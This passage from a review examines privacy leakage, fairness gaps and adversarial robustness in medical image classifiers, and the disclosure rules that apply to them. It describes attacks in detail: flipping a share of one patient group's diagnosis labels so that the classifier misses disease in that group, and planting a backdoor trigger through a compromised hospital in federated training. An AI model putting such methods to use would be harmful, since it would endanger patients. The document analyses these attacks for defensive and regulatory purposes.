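The team also trained networks to recognise pancreatic cancer on 1,625 CT scans from Munich, without pretraining. At a privacy budget of 1.06 the AUC was still 0.956, but the networks began to perform noticeably worse on older patients. Underdiagnosis rates for these scans followed broadly the same trends. The test set had only 325 scans, so the results for individual age groups are uncertain. Still, they suggest that the reassuring result from Aachen may depend on having a large dataset and a similar public one for pretraining, and many hospitals have neither.

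Privacy protection can differ between groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, 2025) attacked networks that classify handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. When they set a separate attack threshold for every record, the attacker's advantage over guessing differed by 4.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups after ordinary training, and by 3.5 after private training. With one threshold for all records, the differences were 2.5 and 2.6, so private training seemed not to reduce the gap. Knolle and colleagues' audit of medical data also scored each record separately, but its main comparison of patient groups used networks without differential privacy.

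### Demographic encoding, fairness gaps and leakage

A network's internal features may encode a patient's age, sex and race. This information might make the patient easier to recognise as part of the training data, and it could also serve as a shortcut to a biased diagnosis. If it does both, removing it would improve privacy and fairness together. Askari and Golnari tested this idea by measuring demographic encoding, fairness gaps and privacy leakage on the same features.

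The researchers used three public foundation models: BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; DINOv2, trained on general images; and RAD-DINO, trained on radiology images. They kept these models' parameters fixed and trained only small classifiers on the features. For each setup they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. Some classifiers were linear, meaning they multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Others were neural networks with one hidden layer of 512 units.

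The table gives the results on CheXpert.

| Features and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC, all records | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, small network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, small network | 0.715 | 0.827 | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
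| RAD-DINO, small network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The small networks leaked far more than the linear classifiers and were no better at diagnosis. Training length affected leakage about as much as size did. When Askari and Golnari trained the RAD-DINO network for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, its attack AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694 and its diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. The small networks again leaked more on the NIH X-rays, but there shorter training sometimes lowered diagnostic AUC, by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP features.

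The shares in the last column are probably too high, because the training sets were random halves of one pool of patients, as in Knolle and colleagues' audit. The full correction by Jälkö and colleagues would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.82 but would not change the order of the classifiers.

To measure encoding, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict each patient's group from the features and recorded the probability it gave to the correct group. They then checked whether more information leaked about patients with strongly encoded traits, controlling for the number of images, the number of findings, how unusual the patient's features were and the size of the group.

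The study used an equivalence test, because a correlation that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there is no link. A correlation counted as effectively zero only if its whole 95% interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and encoding explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. All 72 correlations on CheXpert passed, and none was larger than 0.035. On the NIH X-rays, 22 of 28 met the interval condition. The six exceptions were all negative correlations for age in the small networks, which means these networks leaked slightly less about patients whose age was easier to read.

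Models leaked more about unusual patients: attack scores were higher for those with many findings, rare findings or features unlike anyone else's, as one would expect from Feldman's proof about memorising rare cases. But the characteristics that Askari and Golnari tested, including these, explained only 7% to 30% of the variation between patients when the score did not depend on taking the maximum over a patient's images.

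### Erasing the demographics

Askari and Golnari next used a method called LEACE to remove information about age, sex and race together from the CheXpert features, then retrained the classifiers. LEACE makes the smallest change to the features that gives every group the same average, so that no linear classifier can tell the groups apart on the data used to fit LEACE.

| Small networks on CheXpert | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
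|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack AUC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and white patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The age gaps compare each group with patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group. Erasure narrowed these gaps, most with BiomedCLIP, but lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. It did not improve privacy. The change in the racial gap with BiomedCLIP was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

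The fairness result fits Bernhardt and colleagues' prevalence explanation for underdiagnosis, since erasing age removes much of the shift in young patients' "no finding" scores. Erasure can also move the disadvantage to another age group. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 went from 2.7 percentage points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it. The gaps alone don't show how much of the improvement came from missing less disease in young patients rather than missing more in the reference group.

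Whether a fairness method harms privacy may depend on how it closes the gap between groups, which could explain why the privacy result for erasure differs from Chang and Shokri's. They found that imposing equalised odds made the smallest subgroup easier to attack. Their networks met the constraint by fitting that subgroup's training examples more closely, and training accuracy on the subgroup rose from 50% to 79%. The attack's accuracy on one record rose from 63% to 93%. Erasure removes information from the features and does not push the classifier to fit any examples more closely.

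The attack measured only what the small classifiers leaked, not what the foundation models may have memorised in their own training. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so the CheXpert results may not be typical of a model that has never seen the hospital's images. The fairness gaps came from a separate classifier of the same design, trained on all 10,500 patients, and their intervals are based on three repetitions. Erasure was incomplete. A neural network could still recognise sex from the erased RAD-DINO features with an AUC of 0.994, so non-linear traces of demographics may still affect leakage.

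The comparison between foundation models is less clear than the one between patients. RAD-DINO encoded demographics most strongly and leaked the most information, followed by DINOv2 and then BiomedCLIP on both measures. Richer features could explain both rankings, but three models are too few to tell. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on networks trained end to end on the hospital's own images, as most classifiers in the earlier audits were.

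### Poisoned labels that harm one group

Data poisoning alters the training data, whereas the attacks described so far alter an image after training. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who can change only the labels and wants a classifier to miss disease in one group of patients.

One study used 26,684 chest X-rays that experts had checked for signs of pneumonia. For each of 17 groups in turn, defined by sex, age or both, it changed a share of the group's "pneumonia" labels to "no finding", ranging from 5% to 100%, and trained a network on the altered data. The test labels stayed correct.

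The classifier learned to miss pneumonia mainly in the targeted group, and much of the harm did not show in overall performance. Only 8% of the test images came from people aged 20 or under. If they also made up 8% of the sick patients, a rise in their miss rate from 20% to 60% would raise the overall miss rate by only about three percentage points. The young group's own AUC was also a poor warning, because with 75% of the labels changed it was not significantly lower than before, even though the group's miss rate was significantly higher.

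Comparing groups might not have exposed the attack at first either. The unpoisoned network missed pneumonia less often in young patients than in patients overall. When half of the young patients' labels were changed, their miss rate was still four percentage points below the overall rate. When 75% were changed, it was five points above. Somewhere between those two levels, an audit would have found no gap even though the attack had already harmed young patients.

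An attack on a large group is harder to hide. Women supplied 41% of the test images, so a large increase in their miss rate would also raise the overall miss rate unless men's fell. Kulkarni and colleagues report no significant overall change when the attack targeted women and altered 75% of the labels, but they compared only five training runs for each setting, so the test had little statistical power.

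The study measured a group's vulnerability by how quickly its miss rate diverged from the overall rate as the attacker changed more labels. People aged 20 or under were the most vulnerable age group and people aged 40 to 60 the least, with all three network designs tested. Women were more vulnerable than men with one design and less vulnerable with the other two, so the study found no consistent difference by sex.

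The damage carried over to data from other hospitals. After an attack on patients aged 60 to 80, the measure was 2.54 on the original data, 2.45 on CheXpert and 2.41 on MIMIC-CXR. The damage from the attack on the youngest group did not carry over, but fewer than 1% of the images in those two datasets show people aged 20 or under.

The word "undetectable" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. A hospital could detect a heavy attack by comparing miss rates between groups, if it had correct labels and a record of the classifier's earlier performance. But correct labels are often missing, and an audit can't reveal the harm if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

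### Groups that are easier to attack

A classifier can have equal error rates on ordinary images and unequal ones under attack. Suppose it finds 80% of sick patients in both groups, and an attacker can flip 10% of those correct calls in group A and 30% in group B. Under attack, the true-positive rates become 72% and 56%, and a gap of 16 points opens. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this "robustness bias" and measure it as

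| P(d(x) > b, given that x is in the group and correctly classified) − P(d(x) > b, given that x is outside it and correctly classified) |

where d(x) is the distance from image x to the nearest decision boundary and b is the size of the attack.

The distance d(x) from an image x to the classifier's decision boundary can't be computed exactly for a large network, so the study estimated it in two ways. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary can't be farther away than the altered image. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image, gives a distance within which the averaged answer almost certainly stays the same. On a simple model whose distances could be computed exactly, attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases and smoothing in 101, compared with about 75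 expected from guessing.

On a set of face photographs, every age-estimation network tested was less robust for Black people. Some other differences depended on the network. Adding a penalty during training reduced the bias.

Studies that repeat this measurement on medical images, with patients grouped by sex, age or race, are hard to find. This is surprising, because CheXpert has all the necessary information and the attacks are standard. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, notes that adversarial training usually helps some classes more than others, but these classes are diagnoses or objects, not groups of patients.

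Tran and colleagues proved that equalising accuracy can move the decision boundary closer to many images, but this effect, too, is untested in medical classifiers. Testing it would mean attacking a medical classifier before and after a fairness intervention. The proof doesn't conflict with the review's statement that fairness methods can also strengthen robustness, because robustness there means performance on data from other sources.

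### Federated models under attack

Hospitals often choose federated learning to protect privacy. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained this way withstand altered images. They simulated five hospitals that trained a classifier on top of CLIP, a model that links images with text, without changing CLIP itself. The attacker had full access to the model at one hospital.

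The table shows accuracy under projected gradient descent when the server simply averaged the hospitals' updates. The three datasets come from MedMNIST.

| Perturbation budget | Organs on CT | Colon tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.0% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.03 | 64.4% | 20.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 49.1% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

The paper describes the alterations as visually imperceptible, which it defines as a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.85, but the stronger attacks did not always meet that threshold. At a budget of 0.05, SSIM was 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64 on the three datasets. At 0.03, it was below 0.85 on the kidney images. Only the weakest attack met the threshold on all three datasets, and it still severely degraded the kidney classifier's performance.

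These attacks were also weaker than their budgets suggest. At the largest budget, projected gradient descent took ten steps of 0.003, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.03 from its starting point. At a budget of 0.01, it cut accuracy on the organ images only to 77.0%, while the cruder single-step method, which uses the whole budget at once, cut it to 66.3%. A stronger attack would probably have lowered accuracy further.

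Fime's team compared four ways of combining the hospitals' updates, and the ranking depended on whether they froze CLIP or trained all of it. With CLIP frozen, a method that lets each hospital keep its own normalisation layers (which rescale the network's internal values) had an accuracy of 0% on the organ images under the strongest attack. When the team trained all of CLIP, the same method had an accuracy of 89%. Simple averaging had an accuracy of only 5% under the weakest attack, but the attack changed few of its correct answers, so it had probably failed to learn the task. The 89% is also suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training, and the short attack steps may explain part of it.

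The paper tested two defences. One alters each incoming image again to try to undo the attack. On the organ images, it lowered accuracy under the weakest projected gradient descent attack from 77% to 21%, though the paper describes it as partly recovering accuracy. The other defence adjusts CLIP's features instead of the image, and raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 49% to 53%.

A compromised hospital can also plant a backdoor, which makes the shared model give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain mark. With simple averaging, the mark triggered the chosen answer on 99.9% of colon images, but accuracy on unmarked images was only 19%, so the other hospitals would notice the problem. With a method that keeps each hospital's updates close to the shared model, the mark worked on about half of the images and accuracy on unmarked images stayed at 76%. The second result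 is more worrying because ordinary use would not reveal the backdoor.

Fime and colleagues tested the robustness of models trained in a way that people associate with privacy, but they did not measure how private the models are. They ran no membership inference or reconstruction attacks and did not use differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the model, while robustness limits how much a small change to a new image can change the answer. Neither property implies the other, and theory offers little guidance on how they are related. Differential privacy does give some protection against poisoning, but only when the attacker alters very few records. It limits the ratio between the probabilities of a given training result with and without the alterations. This limit is e^ε for one record and e^(kε) for k records. At a privacy budget (ε) of 1,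 the limit for an attacker who changes 100 labels is at least e^100, which is too large to provide meaningful protection.

### All three properties on one model

No study appears to have measured adversarial robustness, equalised odds and membership inference on the same medical image classifier. Askari and Golnari measured fairness and privacy but did not attack the images. They wrote that they knew of no earlier study that measured encoding, fairness gaps and leakage together. *Fairis* (2026), a paper on joint training, says that most work covers only one or two of fairness, privacy and robustness. It also warns that a rule for combining updates fairly gives a dishonest participant something new to exploit.

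*Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) combines a fairness penalty with a method for handling badly matched image-text pairs in the training data. "Robust" in the title refers to handling these pairs, not to resisting adversarial examples.

Outside imaging, *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) reports both equalised odds and membership inference. The team trained two models on more than a million electrocardiograms to recognise 77 heart conditions. True-positive rates differed by less than 0.1 between age groups and between the sexes, and false-positive rates by less than 0.02. The team calls these differences minimal, but a gap of 0.1 in true-positive rates would mean ten more missed cases per 100 sick patients. The rates also combine all 77 conditions, so results for common conditions can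 hide a large gap in a rare one.

To test privacy, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained a program to distinguish training records from other records using the model's 77 outputs. Its AUC was below 0.6 when the other records came from the same hospital, but above 0.95 for two outside collections. The higher figure mostly reflects differences between the collections, and Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also attribute it to characteristics of the datasets. The same problem affected Knolle and colleagues' attack on two public X-ray models.

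## What papers, device files and reporting rules disclose

A hospital usually can't attack or audit a classifier before buying it, so it relies on what the developer has disclosed in journal articles, a regulator's online summary or the product leaflet. Several teams have counted how many of these documents contain the information a buyer needs. Most of their counts concern fairness.

### Validation studies of commercial products

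The largest survey, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), covers 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. It records whether each study reported the number of patients in each demographic group and whether it reported the product's performance for each group.

| | Studies with patient numbers | Studies with results | Studies with both |
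|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| By age group | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| By race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| By any of these | 392 | 83 | 77 |

About 72% of the studies described their patients by at least one trait, but only 14% also gave results for those groups. Another 27 studies gave results by age without saying how many patients were in each age group, so readers can't work out the margin of error.

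These figures reached the news in September 2026 through an Osaka Metropolitan University press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). It says the 545 studies "reported demographic subgroup data", but only 392 did. It also says that reporting of results by group has not become more common, which the evidence does not establish. The odds that a study gave such results rose by an estimated 4% a year, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. A 13% annual rise would double the odds in about six years, so the data are consistent with either no progress or substantial progress.

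Results by group appeared in 30% of the chest X-ray studies, 10% of the CT studies and 8% of the MRI studies. One chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, accounted for 16 of the 83 studies with such results, while 135 products had only one validation study of any kind. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely as others to report results by group.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how bad a group's results could be without showing in the overall figure. If S is the overall sensitivity and x the group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

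S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Sensitivity in a group can be far below the overall figure if every missed case belongs to that group. In studies of Lunit Insight CXR, average sensitivity was 84% and women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. According to the supplement by Walston and colleagues, the median share of Black patients in the datasets was 9.8%, and sensitivity in a group of that size could be as low as 49% even when overall sensitivity is 95%.

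Strictly, x should be the group's share of the sick patients, because sensitivity is measured only in sick patients. If women were 47% of all patients but 35% of the sick ones, their lowest possible sensitivity would be 54% instead of 66%. This is a worst case, not a prediction of how a product performs, but it shows that sensitivity in a small group could be far below the overall figure.

Many of these studies tested too few patients to reliably detect differences between groups, even if they published results by group. Walston's team calculated that a tuberculosis study needs about 139 sick patients of each sex, and found that 14 of 21 datasets were probably too small. That number is only meant to detect a ten-point difference in sensitivity, between 95% and 85%. By the same formula, detecting a five-point difference around 90% takes about 560 sick patients of each sex.

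### Public summaries of devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorises. Nearly all of these devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This does not always require a new clinical study.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Two other sources give narrower counts. *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, a trade news report from AuntMinnie, covers imaging algorithms, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices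 Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers a single year.

| Survey | Devices | Share that disclosed the information |
|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie | 151 imaging algorithms, 2008–2021 | Participants' demographics: 4% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 AI devices, 1995–2023 | Participants' demographics: 4.5%; results by group: 8.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 AI devices with a clinical study, out of 903 | Information on sex subgroups: 28.7%; on age subgroups: 23.2% |
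| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 168 AI devices, 2024 | Race or ethnicity: 15.5% |

The percentages differ because the teams counted different things. Windecker's 28.7% covers only devices with a reported clinical study. Of all 903 devices, 16% had information on sex subgroups, but the team doesn't make clear whether that always included separate results or sometimes just the numbers of men and women. Lin's team looked for separate results and found them by sex for 49 devices (7%), by age for 37, by race or ethnicity for 17 and by skin tone for one. The rise from 4.5% to 15.5% between Lin's devices and those of 2024 suggests that manufacturers now describe their patients more often, although the two teams may have used different definitions.

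About three quarters of the devices in the two large surveys belong to radiology, but many are not classifiers. The FDA's list includes whole scanners, for which a single sensitivity would mean little. This partly explains why only 24% of Lin's summaries gave a sensitivity. A manufacturer may also have run a test that the summary leaves out, because the FDA may have received results that it did not publish. A hospital that sees only the summary doesn't have the results in either case.

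Japan publishes less about patients. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. None gave results by sex, age or ethnicity, and 16 gave only the number of cases, with no description of the patients. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of these products detected 69% of lung nodules on Siemens scans and 65% on GE scans. At least some companies could therefore break down their results, though none did so by patient group.

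The Japanese inserts also show why results should be reported with their operating threshold. One pneumonia product had a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 36.6% at a low threshold, but 53.8% and 91.6% at a higher one.

Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices like the FDA's, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so nobody can repeat their count there in the same way. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most image classifiers don't need one.

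Lin, Windecker, Kikuchi and Walston did not record whether device files report tests with altered images or membership inference, so the number that do is unknown. Lin's team did record the health risks that manufacturers acknowledged, and found them in only 42 of the 691 summaries. Three of these 42 listed risks, such as a data breach through insecure transmission, that were not algorithm errors, user errors or physical harm.

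### Research on fairness and privacy

Researchers who study fairness disclose more than manufacturers, but often in forms that readers can't compare. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, complain that each team chooses its own fairness measure and training procedure. Researchers also choose their own cutoffs for continuous traits such as age. A later systematic review by the same group found that studies report sex, age and race most often, which is why Walston's team counted those three.

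According to RSNA, the radiologist Paul Yi and colleagues found that only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets gave patients' race or ethnicity. Anyone who tests a classifier on the other datasets can't calculate error rates by race, even if they follow a reporting checklist carefully.

*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. Some gave every setting needed to check the privacy guarantee. Others left out the final privacy budget or the accounting method used to calculate it, and many did not state δ. The review's table of 29 studies that trained networks with added noise lists no accounting method for eight, including five of the nine federated studies. The omission matters because the budget depends heavily on the accounting method, as Erlingsson and colleagues found.

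A verbal description of privacy protection is no substitute for the numerical privacy budget. Mohammadi and colleagues describe budgets of about 5 to 10 as strong protection, and most of the studies they reviewed fall in that range. But at a budget of 8, the formal guarantee alone rules out very little.

Robustness research has a similar gap, since few of the defence papers that Dong and colleagues listed had used AutoAttack.

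### What the checklists ask for

Journals use reporting checklists to make authors describe their methods and results. Five are relevant to medical image classifiers. CLAIM, updated in 2024, covers AI studies in medical imaging. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. FUTURE-AI (2025) gives advice on building and using trustworthy healthcare AI, and STANDING Together (2025) gives advice on documenting and using health datasets.

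In the table, "required" means that authors have to address the item to complete the checklist. None of the five has legal force.

| Checklist | Altered images | Error rates by group | Leaks of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Absent; a general robustness or sensitivity analysis is required | Patients' demographics required; no separate item for results by group | Absent; the method of removing names and other identifiers is required |
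| TRIPOD+AI | Absent | Required, with confidence intervals, for key groups | Absent |
| STARD-AI | Absent | Assessment of bias and fairness required | Absent |
| FUTURE-AI | Protection against attacks recommended | Recommended | Privacy techniques recommended |
| STANDING Together | Absent | Recommended, along with a description of the groups in the data | Absent |

Fairness is the only one of the three properties that most of the checklists cover. Authors can complete TRIPOD+AI without attacking their model or testing whether it reveals its training data. FUTURE-AI mentions both subjects, but its recommendations don't include reporting a perturbation budget, the strongest attack tried or the results for the most exposed patients.

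In CLAIM, "robustness" refers to how much results depend on the researchers' assumptions and settings. In FUTURE-AI, it refers mainly to how well a model handles ordinary variation between scanners and hospitals. A developer could therefore meet either standard of robustness without testing adversarial examples.

Authors may disclose little even when they complete a required item. Under TRIPOD+AI, they should describe any methods they used to make the model fair, but they can answer "none". They should also report results by group, but they decide which groups are important.

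### What the law and official guidance demand

US law has required manufacturers of internet-capable devices to submit a cybersecurity plan since 2023. The FDA explains what it expects in guidance that is not legally binding, though a company that ignores it may have trouble getting a device cleared. The agency's final cybersecurity guidance covers medical devices in general, while its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software deals with classifiers more directly.

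According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the FDA recommends that manufacturers of AI devices write an explicit threat model before they apply. It should cover poisoned training data, altered inputs that evade the model, theft of the model, reconstruction of training data from it and other data leaks. The manufacturer should then choose safeguards and tests that address those threats. The FDA also recommends reporting results for demographic groups.

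The EU's AI Act treats medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them, which includes most image classifiers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The instructions for use must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.

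These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set their start for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. A month later the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies the high-risk duties directly. Until the duties take effect, manufacturers must follow the EU's medical device regulation, which requires security against unauthorised access but doesn't mention adversarial examples.

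| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Altered images | Error rates by group | Leaks of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on internet-capable devices | In force | General security plan required; attacks on classifiers absent | Absent | Absent |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | General threat model and security tests recommended | Absent | General data security recommended |
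| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software | Issued as a draft in January 2025, not binding | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| EU medical device regulation | In force | General IT security required; attacks on classifiers absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Required where appropriate | Required where appropriate | Required where appropriate |

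Neither the AI Act nor the US law sets a perturbation budget or names an attack that a classifier must withstand. This allows the rules to cover new attacks as they appear, but it also allows two manufacturers to choose tests of very different difficulty and both describe their products as compliant. A hospital can distinguish between the products only if it sees the details of the tests.

### The least a usable claim must state

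A hospital can't check the claim that a classifier is "robust to adversarial attacks" unless the developer states the threat model, the perturbation budget, the strongest attack tried and the performance on unaltered images. For example, a developer might report that sensitivity at the recommended threshold falls from 88% to 41% when an attacker who has the model's parameters can change each pixel of a 512-by-512 X-ray by at most 2/255. Although this result is bad, reporting it is useful because the hospital then knows it has to protect its image archive. If the product includes a detector or a purifier, the attack has to target that as well.

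For fairness, the developer has to name the groups, give the number of sick and healthy patients in each, state the threshold and report both error rates with intervals. Suppose a tuberculosis classifier finds 412 of 480 sick women and 455 of 500 sick men at a threshold of 0.3:

| | Sick patients | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 480 | 86% | 83%–89% |
| Men | 500 | 91% | 88%–94% |
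| Difference | | 5 points | 1–9 points |

The table shows that the classifier probably misses disease more often in women than in men, but the gap could be trivial or large. A hospital also needs the same table for false alarms, the source of the labels, and the number of patients in each group who got no result. Problems with labels and missing results don't show up in the error rates.

Developers who make a privacy claim should state what the attacker has access to, how well the attack works on individual patients and what privacy budget they used, if any. Because a low average can hide a few highly exposed patients, they should also report how many patients have an attack AUC above a stated level, such as 0.95. If they trained the model with differential privacy, they should report δ, the accounting method and whether the budget protects one image or all of a patient's images.

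The statements about robustness, fairness and privacy have to describe the same version of the classifier at the same threshold. Otherwise, a company could report each property for a different model. Version numbers are becoming more important because the FDA now lets manufacturers agree on certain future changes in advance, so that they can update a device without a new application. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 16.7% of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had a plan for such changes. An update could alter any of the three properties even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

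### Objections to fuller disclosure

Publishing a classifier's weaknesses could help someone exploit them, and how much it helps depends on what the developer publishes. Experiments by Bortsova and colleagues imply that naming the classifier's design, starting parameters and training data makes it easier for an attacker to build a good substitute model. Stating the attack budget and the classifier's sensitivity under attack doesn't make that easier, but it may show an attacker which product is the easiest target.

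A developer could therefore publish the test results and give the technical details only to regulators and customers under a confidentiality agreement. Withholding those details conflicts with the scientific checklists, which ask authors to describe the model and its data so that others can repeat the work. Secrecy also offers limited protection to products built on public foundation models, because attackers can study those models directly. Software companies often wait to publish a flaw until they have fixed it, but retraining a classifier to resist attacks can take a long time and reduce its accuracy, and hospitals that already use the product need the warning sooner.

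Results for small groups can reveal patients' diagnoses. If a table shows that all three Black women in a test set had cancer, anyone who knows that a particular Black woman took part learns that she had cancer. The usual remedy is to leave out results for groups below a minimum size. This loses little information, because estimates from so few patients are imprecise. If a classifier detects eight of ten sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%.

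When a table leaves out a small group, readers can sometimes recover its figures by subtraction. If the table reports 38 missed cases among 300 sick patients overall, and the published groups add up to 37 missed among 293, the hidden group has one missed case among seven. To prevent this, the developer has to round the totals or merge the small group with another. Leaving groups out also hides results for the smallest groups, for which the classifier may work worst. Combining results from several hospitals can give these groups enough patients to report safely. Where patients have not given their race or other details, Walston and colleagues suggest also testing the product on a separate benchmark dataset that includes this information.

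A third objection is that checklists improve papers more than devices. The survey of radiology products partly supports this, because studies increasingly described their patients but did not clearly become more likely to report results by group. Reporting by group increased more in the FDA's files, where Lin and colleagues found such results for 11 of 437 devices cleared before 2021 (2.5%) and 49 of 254 cleared later (19.3%). The FDA's 2021 recommendations on transparency and bias may have contributed to the increase, but so may well-known audits of chest X-ray classifiers published the same year.

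Some reporting improved after 2021, but the share of summaries with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Manufacturers may have added what regulators were asking about and dropped other information.

A fuller summary also doesn't show that a classifier is better. None of these surveys compared error rates between products that disclose results by group and products that don't. Disclosure can improve devices only if someone acts on it, for instance if a regulator refuses clearance or a hospital buys a different product. Hospitals can make the robustness, fairness and privacy figures a condition of purchase without waiting for the AI Act.
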